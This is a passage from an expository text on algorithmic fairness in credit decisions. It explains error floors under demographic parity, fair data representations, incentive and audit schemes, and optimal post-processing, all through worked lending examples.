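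The same method works for equal opportunity and for equal false positive rates. For equal false positive rates, each band must contain the same share of each group's defaulters. The bands in the example, rounded to whole people, are as follows.

| Band | From group 1 | From group 0 | Share of each group's defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 146 of type 1 | 200 of type 1 | 7.7% |
| Middle | 154 of type 1 | 26 of type 2 | 8.1% |
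| Bottom | 200 of type 2 | 274 of type 2 | 84.2% |

A bank that approves the top two bands has an error rate of 0.166, only 1.6 percentage points above the unconstrained minimum. But the middle band is mostly group 1, so an adversary who approves only that band produces a parity gap of about 0.26, compared with a maximum of 0.20 for the original types. A bureau that guarantees one kind of fairness can therefore make another kind easier to violate.

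These results require the exact probabilities as well as group labels and a known target. Agarwal and Deshpande do not analyse how much accuracy the bureau would lose by estimating the probabilities from a sample, and they report no experiments.

### Preparing data for unknown tasks

A bureau that sells data to many firms may not know any of their targets. In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) study what the bureau can guarantee in that case. They consider seven measures: the parity gap, the gaps in true and false positive rates, the average of those two gaps, and three measures of calibration, meaning whether a given score means the same thing for both groups.

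Hiding the group limits the parity gap for every target but not the gap in true positive rates. Suppose half of each group would repay. The bureau sets Z = 1 for people in group 1 who would repay and people in group 0 who would default, and Z = 0 for everyone else. Half of each group has Z = 1, so Z is independent of group. If a bank approves the people with Z = 1, it approves everyone in group 1 who would repay and no one in group 0 who would, so the true positive rates are 1 and 0.

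In this case Z is also useless for predicting repayment, since half of the people with each value repay. Shen and colleagues prove that the two problems are connected. Their bound uses α, the largest parity gap that any user of the representation can produce, and β, the lowest possible sum of the false positive and false negative rates when predicting the target from Z. β is 0 when prediction is perfect and 1 when Z is useless. Each of the seven measures is at most a constant times the larger of α and β, where the constant depends on the base rates and group sizes. If Z determines the target, people who repay and people who default have different values of Z, so hiding the group across the whole population also hides it among those who repay and among those who default.

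Exact limits come from searching for the worst population and the worst predictor consistent with given values of α and β. Eight possible values of Z are enough to produce the largest gap in true or false positive rates, so the search becomes a linear program with 32 unknowns, which a computer can solve quickly.

When base rates differ, α and β cannot both be zero. In the example population, α is 0.20 and β is 0.29 if the bureau leaves the types unchanged. With the three bands for demographic parity, α falls to 0 and β rises to 0.43. Merging the types also reduces α to 0 but raises β to 1. This trade-off is consistent with the impossibility proof for equalized odds by Lechner and colleagues, because Shen and colleagues require only approximate fairness.

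They argue that having no guarantee when β is high matters less, because firms are unlikely to use inaccurate predictions. That is reasonable for a firm that wants accuracy, but an adversary doesn't care about accuracy, and a lender may profit from predictions only slightly better than guesses. The bureau also can't calculate β without the target. Before it knows how firms will use the data, it can certify only the parity gap. Someone who knows the target has to check the other measures later.

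Shen and colleagues train the encoder with a general-purpose objective, such as reconstruction, plus a penalty on the difference between the two groups' cleaned data. They tested this method on census records, with gender as the group and income as the target, which they did not use to train the encoder. The table compares the method with training on reconstruction alone. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that a model identifies correctly, averaged over the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

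| | Reconstruction only | With the fairness penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy for gender | 84.6% | 57.3% |
| Balanced accuracy for income | 81.1% | 68.1% |
| Parity gap | 0.177 | 0.029 |
| Calculated limit on the parity gap | 0.692 | 0.146 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.096 | 0.038 |
| Calculated limit on the gap in true positive rates | 1 | 1 |

The predictions became much fairer, but income was harder to predict, and the calculated limit on the gap in true positive rates did not rule out a gap of any size. Even the limit of 0.146 depends on the strength of the network used to predict gender, so a stronger network might exceed it.

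The loss was much smaller when the group was unrelated to the targets. In images of objects where colour was independent of shape, size and background, the method reduced balanced accuracy for colour from 93.5% to 50.7%. Accuracy for shape and size rose by four to six percentage points, and accuracy for background fell by 2.5 points. The method worked less well for face recognition, where hiding gender reduced the share of faces correctly identified on the first guess from 49.9% to 34.3%, and the strongest classifier could still predict gender with 75.7% balanced accuracy.

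### Using incentives instead of secrecy

Maio and Chaintreau's method makes profit-seeking firms fair without hiding everyone's group. The publisher merges the data of just enough people to make each firm's most profitable decisions fair, and releases everyone else's data unchanged.

In the earlier lending example, 62 of 100 applicants from group 1 and 48 of 100 from group 0 would repay, and the lender can foresee which ones. The publisher pairs 14 people from group 1 who would repay with 14 from group 0 who would default, and makes the members of each pair indistinguishable. The lender must treat both members of a pair alike, so each pair adds the same number of approvals to both groups and causes one mistake. Among the remaining 172 people, 48 in each group would repay. The lender's most accurate decisions now satisfy demographic parity with 14 mistakes, the fewest possible.

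When there are several firms, the publisher has to pair people who differ on one firm's target and match on every other firm's target, so that it corrects that firm's decisions without affecting the others. This requires enough people with every combination of outcomes.

Maio and Chaintreau analyse this in a model with two equal groups, where each person independently has the same fixed chance of being a good prospect for each firm. For a population of size |V| and n firms, the expected cost of fairness grows in proportion to n√|V|, while the expected cost of hiding the groups grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2)√|V|. They prove that, with probability at least 70%, the publisher can use incentives to avoid the whole extra cost of secrecy.

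That proof requires at least 2^20 people, or about a million, and sets the number of firms at a quarter of the base-2 logarithm of the population. This gives five firms for a million people, and ten firms would require about a trillion people. The method may well work for more firms, but the proof doesn't establish that. The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, since lenders and insurers often want to predict related things, and their targets may be correlated with the group. Maio and Chaintreau say that correlated targets are more challenging and caution against concluding that incentives generally make fairness possible without losing accuracy.

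The publisher must also know what each firm wants to predict. A firm could misstate its interests to obtain more revealing data and then use the data for something else. Maio and Chaintreau suggest audits that compare each firm's actual decisions with its expected ones.

Giving each firm its own cleaned version can avoid the cost of secrecy only if firms don't share data. In the earlier example with four people, neither the bank's ideal version nor the insurer's reveals anyone's group on its own, but together they identify every person because each has a different combination of labels.

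### Trusting the user and checking the results

If incentives work only with audits, a regulator could instead give the bank the original data and audit its decisions. The cost of mistrust is then zero. McNamara and colleagues, who developed the theory of cleaned data, wrote in 2019 that sharing the original data may be preferable when there is good reason to trust a single user, for example because it reports its decisions to a regulator and faces enforceable penalties for unfairness. They consider fair representations most useful when the user has a financial reason to ignore fairness, or when a publisher releases data to users whose aims it can't foresee.

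Audits can enforce fairness even when a lender has a financial reason to ignore it, if the penalties are large enough. In the earlier profit calculation, exact parity reduced a group-blind lender's earnings from 0.40 to 0.10 per applicant, so it has a reason to comply only if the expected penalty is more than 0.30 per applicant. If the regulator catches one violation in five, the fine must exceed 1.50 per applicant. A lender that may use group labels and random choices earns 0.34 at exact parity, so at the same detection rate a fine of just over 0.30 per applicant would be enough. A regulator that allows more accurate ways of being fair can therefore enforce fairness with smaller penalties.

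Audits also need enough decisions to distinguish unfairness from chance. With 500 applicants from each group and approval rates of 60% and 40%, the standard error of the measured gap is about 0.03, so a true gap of 0.20 is easy to detect. A small lender with only 25 applicants from each group could plausibly attribute the same gap to chance, because the standard error is about 0.14. When a publisher releases data to anyone who wants them, the regulator may not know whose decisions to audit.

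## The minimum error forced by unequal base rates

A regulator can enforce parity by auditing a lender's decisions or having a bureau clean the data. Either way, some decisions must be wrong if the two groups repay at different rates. Zhao and Gordon proved in 2019 that under exact demographic parity, where both groups are approved at the same rate, the joint error (the sum of the two groups' error rates) is at least the difference between their base rates. In the example population, the base rates are 0.62 and 0.48, so any rule that satisfies parity has a joint error of at least 0.14.

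### The proof

Let b_1 and b_0 be the two groups' base rates, a_1 and a_0 their approval rates, and e_1 and e_0 their error rates.

Consider one group at a time. A lender that made no mistakes would approve exactly the people who would repay, so the group's approval rate would equal its base rate. Approving someone who will default pushes the approval rate up, and refusing someone who would repay pushes it down. The difference a − b is therefore the share of the group wrongly approved minus the share wrongly refused. The error rate e is the sum of the same two shares, so

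|a − b| ≤ e

Under parity, both groups have the same approval rate a. The difference in base rates then splits into two parts, each of which is at most one group's error rate:

b_1 − b_0 = (b_1 − a) + (a − b_0) ≤ e_1 + e_0

The theorem is that at least one group's error rate is at least half the difference in base rates. Here the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.14, the difference in base rates, so at least one of them is 0.07 or more.

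The proof makes no assumption about the data the lender has, how it trains its classifier, whether it knows anyone's group or whether it makes some decisions at random. The minimum error therefore applies even to a lender that knows in advance who will repay.

The NeurIPS 2019 reviewers of Zhao and Gordon's paper disagreed about how much this adds. One thought the paper had great teaching value but called its findings "too much obvious". Another wanted less space for the simpler results and more for the ones about representations. This reviewer also pointed out that Menon and Williamson had already quantified a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but later accepted that the simpler results were more novel than they first seemed. Menon and Williamson's formula gives the exact loss but requires η_Y and η_S for every kind of applicant, while this floor requires only two base rates.

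Collecting more data can't lower the minimum error, because the proof holds even if the lender knows everything. Equal opportunity doesn't force a minimum error, because a perfect predictor satisfies it whatever the base rates are.

### When some gap remains

Few real classifiers have a parity gap of exactly zero. If the approval rates differ, the same argument has one more term:

b_1 − b_0 = (b_1 − a_1) + (a_1 − a_0) + (a_0 − b_0)

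The first and last terms are again at most e_1 and e_0, so

e_1 + e_0 ≥ (b_1 − b_0) − |a_1 − a_0|

Zhao and Gordon state the floor on joint error as the base-rate difference minus the size of the parity gap. In the example, if a regulator allows a gap of 0.10, the floor falls from 0.14 to 0.04. It disappears if the gap is 0.14 or more.

Taking the size of the gap discards its direction, and with it some of the result. Moving the gap to the left side of the equation before taking sizes gives a stronger version:

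e_1 + e_0 ≥ |(b_1 − b_0) − (a_1 − a_0)|

A lender that approves only type 2 has a gap of −0.20. The first version gives a floor of −0.06 on the joint error, which restricts nothing, while the second gives 0.34. The second version also covers gaps that are too large. Approving only type 1 produces a gap of 0.20, which exceeds the difference in base rates by 0.06, so the joint error must be at least 0.06. A rule must therefore make mistakes whenever the gap in its approval rates differs from the difference in base rates, as it does under parity.

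A rule can match the difference in base rates and still be inaccurate. A lender that approves all of type 1 and a random 30% of type 2 has a gap of exactly 0.14, so the lower bound on its joint error is zero, but its actual joint error is 0.48. Zhao and Gordon note that the inequality is only a necessary condition for a small joint error, and leave open whether some other condition would be sufficient.

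### When a lender can reach the floor

The two inequalities in the proof become equalities when the lender never wrongly approves anyone in group 1, the group with the higher base rate, and never wrongly refuses anyone in group 0. The lender with perfect foresight described at the beginning can meet both conditions at any common approval rate between 0.48 and 0.62 if it knows each applicant's group.

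Knowing who will repay is not enough to reach the floor if the lender doesn't know which group each applicant belongs to. If it knows only who will repay, it can choose only what share of repayers and what share of defaulters to approve. Because group 1 has a higher proportion of repayers, the two groups' approval rates are equal only if the lender approves the same share of repayers as of defaulters. Knowing who will repay is then useless, and the lender's best option is to approve everyone, with a joint error of 0.38 + 0.52 = 0.90, more than six times the floor.

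Zhao and Gordon give a more extreme example, in the 2019 version, where the minimum error is reached. If everyone in group 1 would repay and everyone in group 0 would default, the base rates differ by 1. A lender that approves everyone makes no mistakes in group 1 and is always wrong in group 0, so its joint error is exactly 1. The lender doesn't need to predict who will repay or know which group an applicant belongs to.

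In the 2022 journal version, Zhao and Gordon constructed an algorithm to show that the lower bound can be achieved. It converts the Bayes-optimal classifiers, which may be unfair, into a randomized classifier that is as accurate as a fair classifier can be. When outcomes are fully predictable, a lender needs only two random choices, one for each group. To approve 55% of each group in the example, the lender would give each person in group 1 who would repay a 55/62 chance of approval, or about 0.89. In group 0, it would approve everyone who would repay and give each person who would default a 7/52 chance of approval, or about 0.13.

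When outcomes are uncertain, even the best fair rule may have an error far above the floor. In the example population, some people of both types default, so a lender that knows only type and group risks a mistake whenever it approves someone in group 1. If it approves nobody in group 1, parity requires it to refuse everyone in group 0, including the 48% who would repay. Its most accurate fair rule, which uses the three bands described earlier, has a joint error of 0.42.

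### The floor on overall error

A lender usually cares less about joint error than about its overall error rate, which weights each group by its share of the population:

overall error = π_S e_1 + (1 − π_S) e_0

Neither weight is less than the smaller group's share, so the overall error is at least that share times the joint error. Under exact parity, therefore,

overall error ≥ min(π_S, 1 − π_S) × (b_1 − b_0)

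With groups of equal size, the minimum error in the example is 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07. This matches the opening case, where a lender with perfect foresight made 14 mistakes among 200 applicants.

The minimum overall error is lower when one group is small, because the lender can make all its mistakes in that group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants belong to group 1, the base rates are still 0.62 and 0.48, and the lender can foresee who will repay.

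| Common approval rate | Error rate in group 1 | Error rate in group 0 | Joint error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.070 |
| 0.48 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.126 |

All three rates have the same joint error and satisfy parity exactly. A lender that wants the lowest overall error will choose 0.62 and give loans to 14 people in the minority who will default. If the minority had the higher base rate, the lender would choose 0.48 instead and turn away 14 people in the minority who would have repaid. In both cases, the majority gets the same decisions it would get from a perfectly accurate lender. Choosing 0.55 would give both groups the same error rate but raise the total number of mistakes from 14 to 70. A regulator that requires only parity lets the lender choose among these rates.

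The choice also depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted. Let c_Y be the weight on false positives in the cost-sensitive risk R_Y. Lowering group 1's approval rate to 0.48 adds 0.14 × π_S(1 − c_Y) to this risk, and raising group 0's to 0.62 adds 0.14 × (1 − π_S)c_Y. The floor on R_Y is the smaller of the two amounts. If the groups are equal in size and a default is four times as bad as a missed good customer, the amounts are 0.014 and 0.056. The lender would therefore achieve parity by refusing good applicants in group 1, and nobody in group 0 would gain a loan.

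### Total error and added error

The floor limits the total error of a fair classifier, which includes mistakes the lender would have made anyway. To get a lower limit on the error that fairness adds, we have to subtract the unconstrained classifier's error:

joint error added by parity ≥ (b_1 − b_0) − joint error without a fairness limit

In the example, the unconstrained lender already has a joint error of 0.30, so the right side is 0.14 − 0.30 = −0.16. Parity can't reduce the error of the most accurate rule, so the increase is at least zero and a negative lower bound adds no information. The true increase is 0.12 for a group-aware lender and 0.60 for a group-blind one.

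The result gives a positive lower bound on the added error only if the unconstrained classifier's joint error is smaller than the difference in base rates. This requires accurate predictions, very unequal base rates, or both, so the bound becomes more relevant as prediction improves. In the census data that Zhao and Gordon used for their experiment, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, a difference of 0.197. An ordinary neural network had a joint error of 0.275, so the bound was not positive. If better data reduced the joint error to 0.10, parity would have to add at least 0.097.

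The floor can also be high when parity adds no error. Suppose the lender in the example has no information about its applicants. It approves everyone with or without a fairness requirement, so parity doesn't change its error, but the floor is still 0.14.

Parity can also add error when the base rates are equal and the floor is therefore zero. Suppose 60% of each group would repay. The lender can tell from its records exactly who in group 1 would repay, but its records on group 0 don't help it predict repayment. A group-aware lender approves 60% of group 1 and makes no mistakes. It approves everyone in group 0 and is wrong about 40% of them. Under parity, its best option is to approve a random 60% of group 0 instead, which raises that group's error rate from 0.40 to 0.48 and adds 0.08 to the joint error. The extra mistakes come from a difference in how predictable the two groups are, which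 base rates don't measure.

### Floors for cleaned data

When a bureau cleans the data, it doesn't know which classifier the bank will train, so an error floor based on one classifier's parity gap is of limited use. Zhao and Gordon therefore derived three floors that depend only on how different the two groups' cleaned data are, each using a different measure of that difference.

Total variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any one event. For the cleaned data Z, the event can be any set of values that a bank might approve, so d_TV is the largest parity gap that any user can produce. For the target, where only two outcomes are possible, d_TV is the difference in base rates. Replacing one classifier's gap with the largest possible gap gives

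e_1 + e_0 ≥ (b_1 − b_0) − d_TV(Z)

where d_TV(Z) is the distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. This floor needs no further condition. If the largest gap exceeds the difference in base rates, the right side is negative and the inequality is true but empty.

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much information one observation gives about which of two distributions it came from, if both were equally likely beforehand. When the groups are equal in size, the divergence in bits is 1 minus the conditional entropy H(S|Z). The square root of the divergence, d_JS, is a distance.

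The squared Hellinger distance is half the sum, over all possible values, of (√P − √Q)², where P and Q are the probabilities that the two distributions assign to a value. Its square root, d_H, is also a distance.

The floors for these two distances have the same form:

e_1 + e_0 ≥ (d_JS(Y) − d_JS(Z))² / 2, provided that d_JS(Z) ≤ d_JS(Y)

e_1 + e_0 ≥ (d_H(Y) − d_H(Z))² / 2, provided that d_H(Z) ≤ d_H(Y)

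Here d(Y) compares the two groups' outcomes and d(Z) compares their cleaned data. Both proofs follow the route of the original theorem. Take three steps, from group 1's outcomes to the decisions about group 1, from there to the decisions about group 0, and from there to group 0's outcomes. The direct distance between the two groups' outcomes is no longer than this route. The middle step is at most d(Z), because processing data can't make two groups easier to tell apart. The square of each outer step is at most the total variation distance for that group, which is at most its error rate. Therefore

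d(Y) ≤ √e_1 + d(Z) + √e_0

Since √e_1 + √e_0 is at most √(2(e_1 + e_0)), moving d(Z) to the left and squaring both sides gives the floor.

The condition is needed because squaring hides a negative sign. Suppose the bureau in the lender's case passes on everything, including each person's group and whether they will repay. The bank can then predict perfectly, so its joint error can be zero. But d_H(Z) is 1 and d_H(Y) is 0.10, so without the condition the formula would give a floor of 0.41.

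The next table shows all three floors for the example when a bureau randomly reports the wrong type for some applicants. The last column gives the lowest joint error a bank could achieve using those reports.

| Share misreported | Largest parity gap | Total variation floor | Jensen-Shannon floor | Hellinger floor | Lowest joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | None | None | None | 0.30 |
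| 20% | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.0072 | 0.0050 | 0.90 |

The total variation floor is by far the strongest here, and Zhao and Gordon show that it is always the strongest when the cleaned data are identically distributed in the two groups. The Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger floors can still be useful when an outcome is rare and the cleaning is incomplete. Suppose 10% of group 1 and nobody in group 0 has Y = 1, and the cleaned data consist of a single yes-or-no entry, which is "yes" for 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 0. The largest gap and the difference in base rates are both 10 percentage points, so the total variation floor is zero. The Jensen-Shannon floor is 0.010 and the Hellinger floor is 0.012. Both are small, but because they are above zero, perfect prediction is impossible.

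A NeurIPS reviewer asked when a bureau could feasibly calculate these distances, since total variation is intractable for continuous data with many columns. A bureau might use a neural network to estimate d_TV(Z) from the largest parity gap it can find. A weak network would underestimate the distance, and subtracting too small a number would make the floor too high. If it found a gap of only 0.02 in the unaltered types, the bureau would announce a floor of 0.12, when the valid floor is zero. A weak network therefore exaggerates the proven loss of accuracy, as well as making cleaned data look fairer than they are.

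### More than two groups

With more than two groups, the first step of the proof still applies to each group, so the error rates add up to at least the total distance between the groups' base rates and the common approval rate. The floor is the smallest total distance the lender can get by choosing the common rate. For a yes-or-no target, the best choice is the median base rate. With base rates of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.30, the lender would approve 48% of each group, and the error rates would add up to at least 0.14 + 0 + 0.18 = 0.32.

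Zhao and Gordon consider more than two groups in their 2022 version. They find that the floor generally has no closed formula, but that it can be computed efficiently with a linear program. They call this the TV-Barycenter problem because its solution is a distribution that is central as measured by total variation distance.

The difficulty is easiest to see when the target also has several classes. Suppose a lender has to predict whether each loan will be repaid on time, repaid late or not repaid. There are three groups, each with a different most common outcome, which has a share of 60%, while the other two outcomes have 20% each. The median share of each outcome across the groups is 20%. These medians add up to only 60%, so they can't be used as the predicted shares, which have to be chosen together. One solution is to give every group the first group's distribution. The first group can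 then be predicted without error, and each of the other two has an error rate of at least 0.40. The lowest possible sum of the error rates is 0.80.

### Fairness violations and predictive signal

Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error applies only to parity. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, May 2026) proves a limit on how much information about the target any encoder can preserve when it nearly satisfies both parity and equalized odds. The paper's title result is that satisfying a finite list of fairness criteria can never certify that two groups have the same data.

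For yes-or-no decisions, the theorem follows from a piece of arithmetic. A group's approval rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the remaining share times its false positive rate. Subtracting group 0's approval rate from group 1's and rearranging gives

parity gap = b_1 × (gap in true positive rates) + (1 − b_1) × (gap in false positive rates) + (b_1 − b_0) × (group 0's true positive rate − its false positive rate)

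The first two terms are violations of equalized odds. The last contains the predictive signal, which is the approval rate of people who would repay minus that of people who would default. A perfect predictor has a signal of 1, and a rule that ignores the target has a signal of 0. If the lender in the example approves only type 1, the three terms are 0.075, 0.031 and 0.094, which add up to the parity gap of 0.20.

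Let ε be the size of the parity gap and ρ the larger of the two gaps in true and false positive rates. The weights b_1 and 1 − b_1 add up to 1, so the first two terms together are at most ρ in size. The signal term therefore can't exceed ε + ρ. A matching equation gives the same result for group 1's signal, so for either group

|b_1 − b_0| × signal ≤ ε + ρ

The table compares the two sides for four rules from earlier sections, using whichever group has the larger signal.

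| Rule | ε | ρ | Signal | Base-rate difference × signal | ε + ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 0.14 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Approve type 1 only | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Approve the top two of three bands | 0 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Approve everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three bands satisfy parity and keep a strong signal, but only by violating equalized odds. If the base rates differ and ε and ρ are both zero, the signal must also be zero.

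Matsui Smola and Smola prove the inequality for an encoder's whole output Z, which may have many columns and take many values. They represent each distribution of Z by a different vector and use distances between vectors in place of differences between rates. The same equation holds because a group's overall distribution is still a weighted average of its distributions for people who would repay and people who would default. Any encoder that preserves a signal must therefore allow a parity violation, an equalized-odds violation or both, and the minimum total violation grows in proportion to the difference in base rates.

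They also show that some encoders reach the limit. A perfect prediction of the target, for instance, satisfies equalized odds exactly, and in the example it has ε = 0.14, ρ = 0 and a signal of 1. Replacing it with a constant for a random half of the population halves every difference between distributions, so ε falls to 0.07, the signal falls to 0.5 and ρ stays at zero. The two sides of the inequality remain equal.

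This construction works only up to the strongest signal that features satisfying equalized odds can carry. When the encoder sees only the two types, that maximum is zero, because the mix of types among people who would repay differs between the groups, so no encoder for this population can reach the limit with a positive signal. In tests on three real datasets, Matsui Smola and Smola found that most features produced by existing fair encoders were also well below the limit. No method can exceed the limit, because the underlying equation is true of any set of people.

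The theorem also leads to a floor on overall error for decisions that satisfy equalized odds. In that case ρ is zero, and the signal is exactly the parity gap divided by the difference in base rates. The overall error is π_Y times the false negative rate plus 1 − π_Y times the false positive rate, so it is at least the smaller of π_Y and 1 − π_Y times the sum of the two rates. That sum is 1 minus the signal, if the signal is positive. Therefore

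overall error ≥ min(π_Y, 1 − π_Y) × (1 − |parity gap| / |b_1 − b_0|)

In the example, the smaller of π_Y and 1 − π_Y is 0.45. With a parity gap of 0.14, the minimum error is zero, which a perfect predictor achieves. The minimum rises to 0.225 with a gap of 0.07, and to 0.45 with exact parity, which is the error rate of a lender that approves everyone. If exact parity were the only requirement, a lender that knows each applicant's group and predicts outcomes perfectly could keep its error rate to 0.07, so also requiring equalized odds makes the minimum error more than six times as high.

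## The lowest error possible under parity when outcomes are uncertain

Because base rates differ, the error rate under parity in the example population must be at least 0.07, but a lender that can't foresee who will repay may be unable to get it that low. Later work replaced this lower bound with the exact minimum for such a lender.

### One approval rate for both groups

The best rule under parity approves the same top share of each group, as with Agarwal and Deshpande's three bands. A group-aware lender therefore only has to choose that share.

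| Common approval rate | Error rate in group 1 | Error rate in group 0 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The best approval rate is 0.6, which gives the same error rate as the bands, 0.21. This is 6 percentage points above the 0.15 the lender could achieve without a fairness requirement. Decisions for group 1 don't change. In group 0, the lender approves 100 of the 300 type 2 applicants at random. Eighty of them default and 20 repay, so the lender makes a net 60 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. An approval rate of 0.5 would add one more percentage point of error overall but would give the two groups the same error rate.

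Parity adds 30 points of error for a group-blind lender, compared with 6 for a group-aware one. Approving a type 2 applicant adds an average of 0.6 mistakes for either lender, but four in ten of the group-blind lender's extra approvals go to group 1, which cancels most of their effect on the gap. The group-blind lender therefore has to approve 500 extra applicants instead of 100, which adds five times as many mistakes. The group-aware lender avoids this by giving type 2 applicants a one-in-three chance of a loan if they are in group 0 and no chance if they are in group 1. The law may forbid treating the groups differently in this way.

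### Error as a distance

*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) extends this calculation to any number of groups and outcomes. It describes the minimum error as the solution to a Wasserstein-barycenter problem, which is easiest to understand with two outcomes.

Each applicant can be placed on a line from 0 to 1 at their score, which is their probability of repaying. Approving an applicant moves them to 1, and refusing moves them to 0. A type 1 applicant has a score of 0.9, so approval moves them by 0.1 and refusal by 0.9. Each distance equals the probability that the decision is a mistake, so the error rate is the average distance that the lender moves applicants.

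The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance needed to rearrange one into the other. Finding the rearrangement that achieves this minimum is called optimal transport, and is often pictured as reshaping a pile of sand with the least work. Here, the starting distribution is a group's scores, and the final distribution has a share r at 1 and the rest at 0. The Wasserstein distance between them is the lowest error rate the lender can achieve when approving a share r of the group.

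Parity requires the same final shape for every group. A barycenter is the distribution with the smallest total distance from several others, much like the best meeting place for people who live in different towns. In this problem it can only have people at 0 and 1, because those are the only decisions. If P_a is the distribution of scores in group a, then

lowest error under parity = minimum over Q of the sum over groups of (group's share of the population) × W(P_a, Q)

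where Q is the common distribution of decisions and W is the Wasserstein distance. For the example population, the best plan is as follows.

| Starting point | Moved to "approve" | Moved to "refuse" | Contribution to the group's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, score 0.9 | 60% of the group | None | 0.06 |
| Group 1, score 0.2 | None | 40% of the group | 0.08 |
| Group 0, score 0.9 | 40% of the group | None | 0.04 |
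| Group 0, score 0.2 | 20% of the group | 40% of the group | 0.24 |

The distances are 0.14 for group 1 and 0.28 for group 0, which average 0.21.

With more than two outcomes, a score is a list of probabilities. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying on time, a 30% chance of repaying late and a 20% chance of not repaying. The distance from this list to "on time" is half the sum of the absolute differences between (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (1, 0, 0). This is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, which is again the probability that predicting "on time" is wrong, so the same formula applies.

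If outcomes are certain, everyone's score is 0 or 1. The lender then has to change only enough decisions to equalize the groups' approval rates, and the formula reduces to Zhao and Gordon's floor. When outcomes are uncertain, parity adds no error if the groups have identical distributions of scores, but Xian and colleagues point out that this can also be true when the distributions differ. Suppose group 1 stays as it is, while 60% of group 0 has a score of 0.7 and 40% has a score of 0.4. The base rate is 0.58 in group 0 and 0.62 in group 1, but the most accurate rule already approves 60% of each group.

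### Turning scores into fair decisions

The formula leads directly to a way of adjusting an existing model, known as post-processing:

1. Train a model to estimate each person's probability of each outcome, using their group as an input.
2. Find the common distribution of decisions with the smallest total distance from the groups' scores.
3. Work out the best way to move each group's scores to that distribution, and apply the same moves to new applicants.

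If the scores take a limited number of values, a single linear program can do steps 2 and 3. The plan may split people who share a score, as it does for type 2 in group 0, and the lender decides at random in those proportions. If the scores vary continuously, no split is needed. With two outcomes, each group has one cut-off, and with three outcomes, three boundaries meet in a Y shape. To allow some gap between the groups, the lender can let each group have its own distribution of decisions and limit how far these distributions differ.

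The result is optimal only if the lender may use group membership and make random decisions, and the scores are the true probabilities. If the scores are wrong, the decisions still satisfy parity, because the lender moves every group to the same distribution whether or not the scores are correct. But the decisions may be less accurate. Suppose the lender believes that 60% of type 2 applicants repay, when only 20% do. It will approve everyone, with an error rate of 0.45. Xian and colleagues prove that the extra error is at most the average difference between the estimated and true probabilities, summed over the outcomes. Here the limit is 0.40 and the extra error is 0.24.

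If the scores are calibrated within each group, meaning that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 repay, the method makes the best possible use of them, but they may still contain little information. A model that gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.62 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.48 is perfectly calibrated, but the best fair rule based on it is to approve everyone.

### The curve of error against gap

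A regulator deciding how much of a gap to tolerate needs to know the lowest error for every possible limit. Zeng and colleagues derive this whole curve. For two groups, the group-aware lender's cut-offs depend on a single number t:

cut-off for group 1 = 1/2 + t / (2π_S)

cut-off for group 0 = 1/2 − t / (2(1 − π_S))

(One corollary in their preprint omits the 2 in these denominators, although the theorem behind it is correct.)

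The lender adds t to its error for each further unit by which it narrows the gap. Suppose it approves a small additional share ε of group 0, choosing people at the cut-off. These people are a share (1 − π_S)ε of the population. Each approval adds 1 − 2 × (cut-off) mistakes on average, which equals t / (1 − π_S), so together the approvals add tε to the error. Refusing the same share of group 1 at its cut-off also adds tε. If the two amounts differed, the lender could reduce its error by changing more decisions in the group with the smaller amount and fewer in the other.

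In the example, t is 0.3 and the cut-offs are 0.8 and 0.2. Type 2 applicants score exactly 0.2, so the lender approves some of those in group 0 at random.

| Largest gap allowed | Floor from base rates | Lowest error, group-aware | Lowest error, group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.225 |
| 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.300 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.195 | 0.375 |
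| 0 | 0.070 | 0.210 | 0.450 |

Both curves are straight lines because the lender changes its decisions for only one type of applicant. With more types, t would rise as the limit became stricter, producing the convex curve described earlier.

Zeng and colleagues prove that these rules cover the whole Pareto frontier, the set of rules for which improving either accuracy or fairness worsens the other. For more than two groups under exact parity, each group has its own t, and the values add up to zero. This means the common approval rate is the best one, because a small change in it would add as many mistakes in some groups as it avoided in others.

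Equal opportunity has a similar curve, but the lender may change different decisions to achieve it. In the example, the true positive rates are 0.87 for group 1 and 0.75 for group 0. Raising group 0's rate to 0.87 would mean approving 145 more type 2 applicants, which adds 8.7 points of error. Lowering group 1's rate to 0.75 would mean refusing about 42 type 1 applicants, which adds only 3.3 points. The most accurate way to equalize opportunity in this population is therefore to turn away good applicants from group 1 without giving any more loans to group 0.

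### What a representation can preserve

Those curves describe decisions. A bureau that cleans data needs to know how much Z can reveal about the target while revealing little about the group. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022) measure both with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about something else. They study every pair of values that a representation can achieve for I(Y;Z), the information about the target, and I(S;Z), the information about the group.

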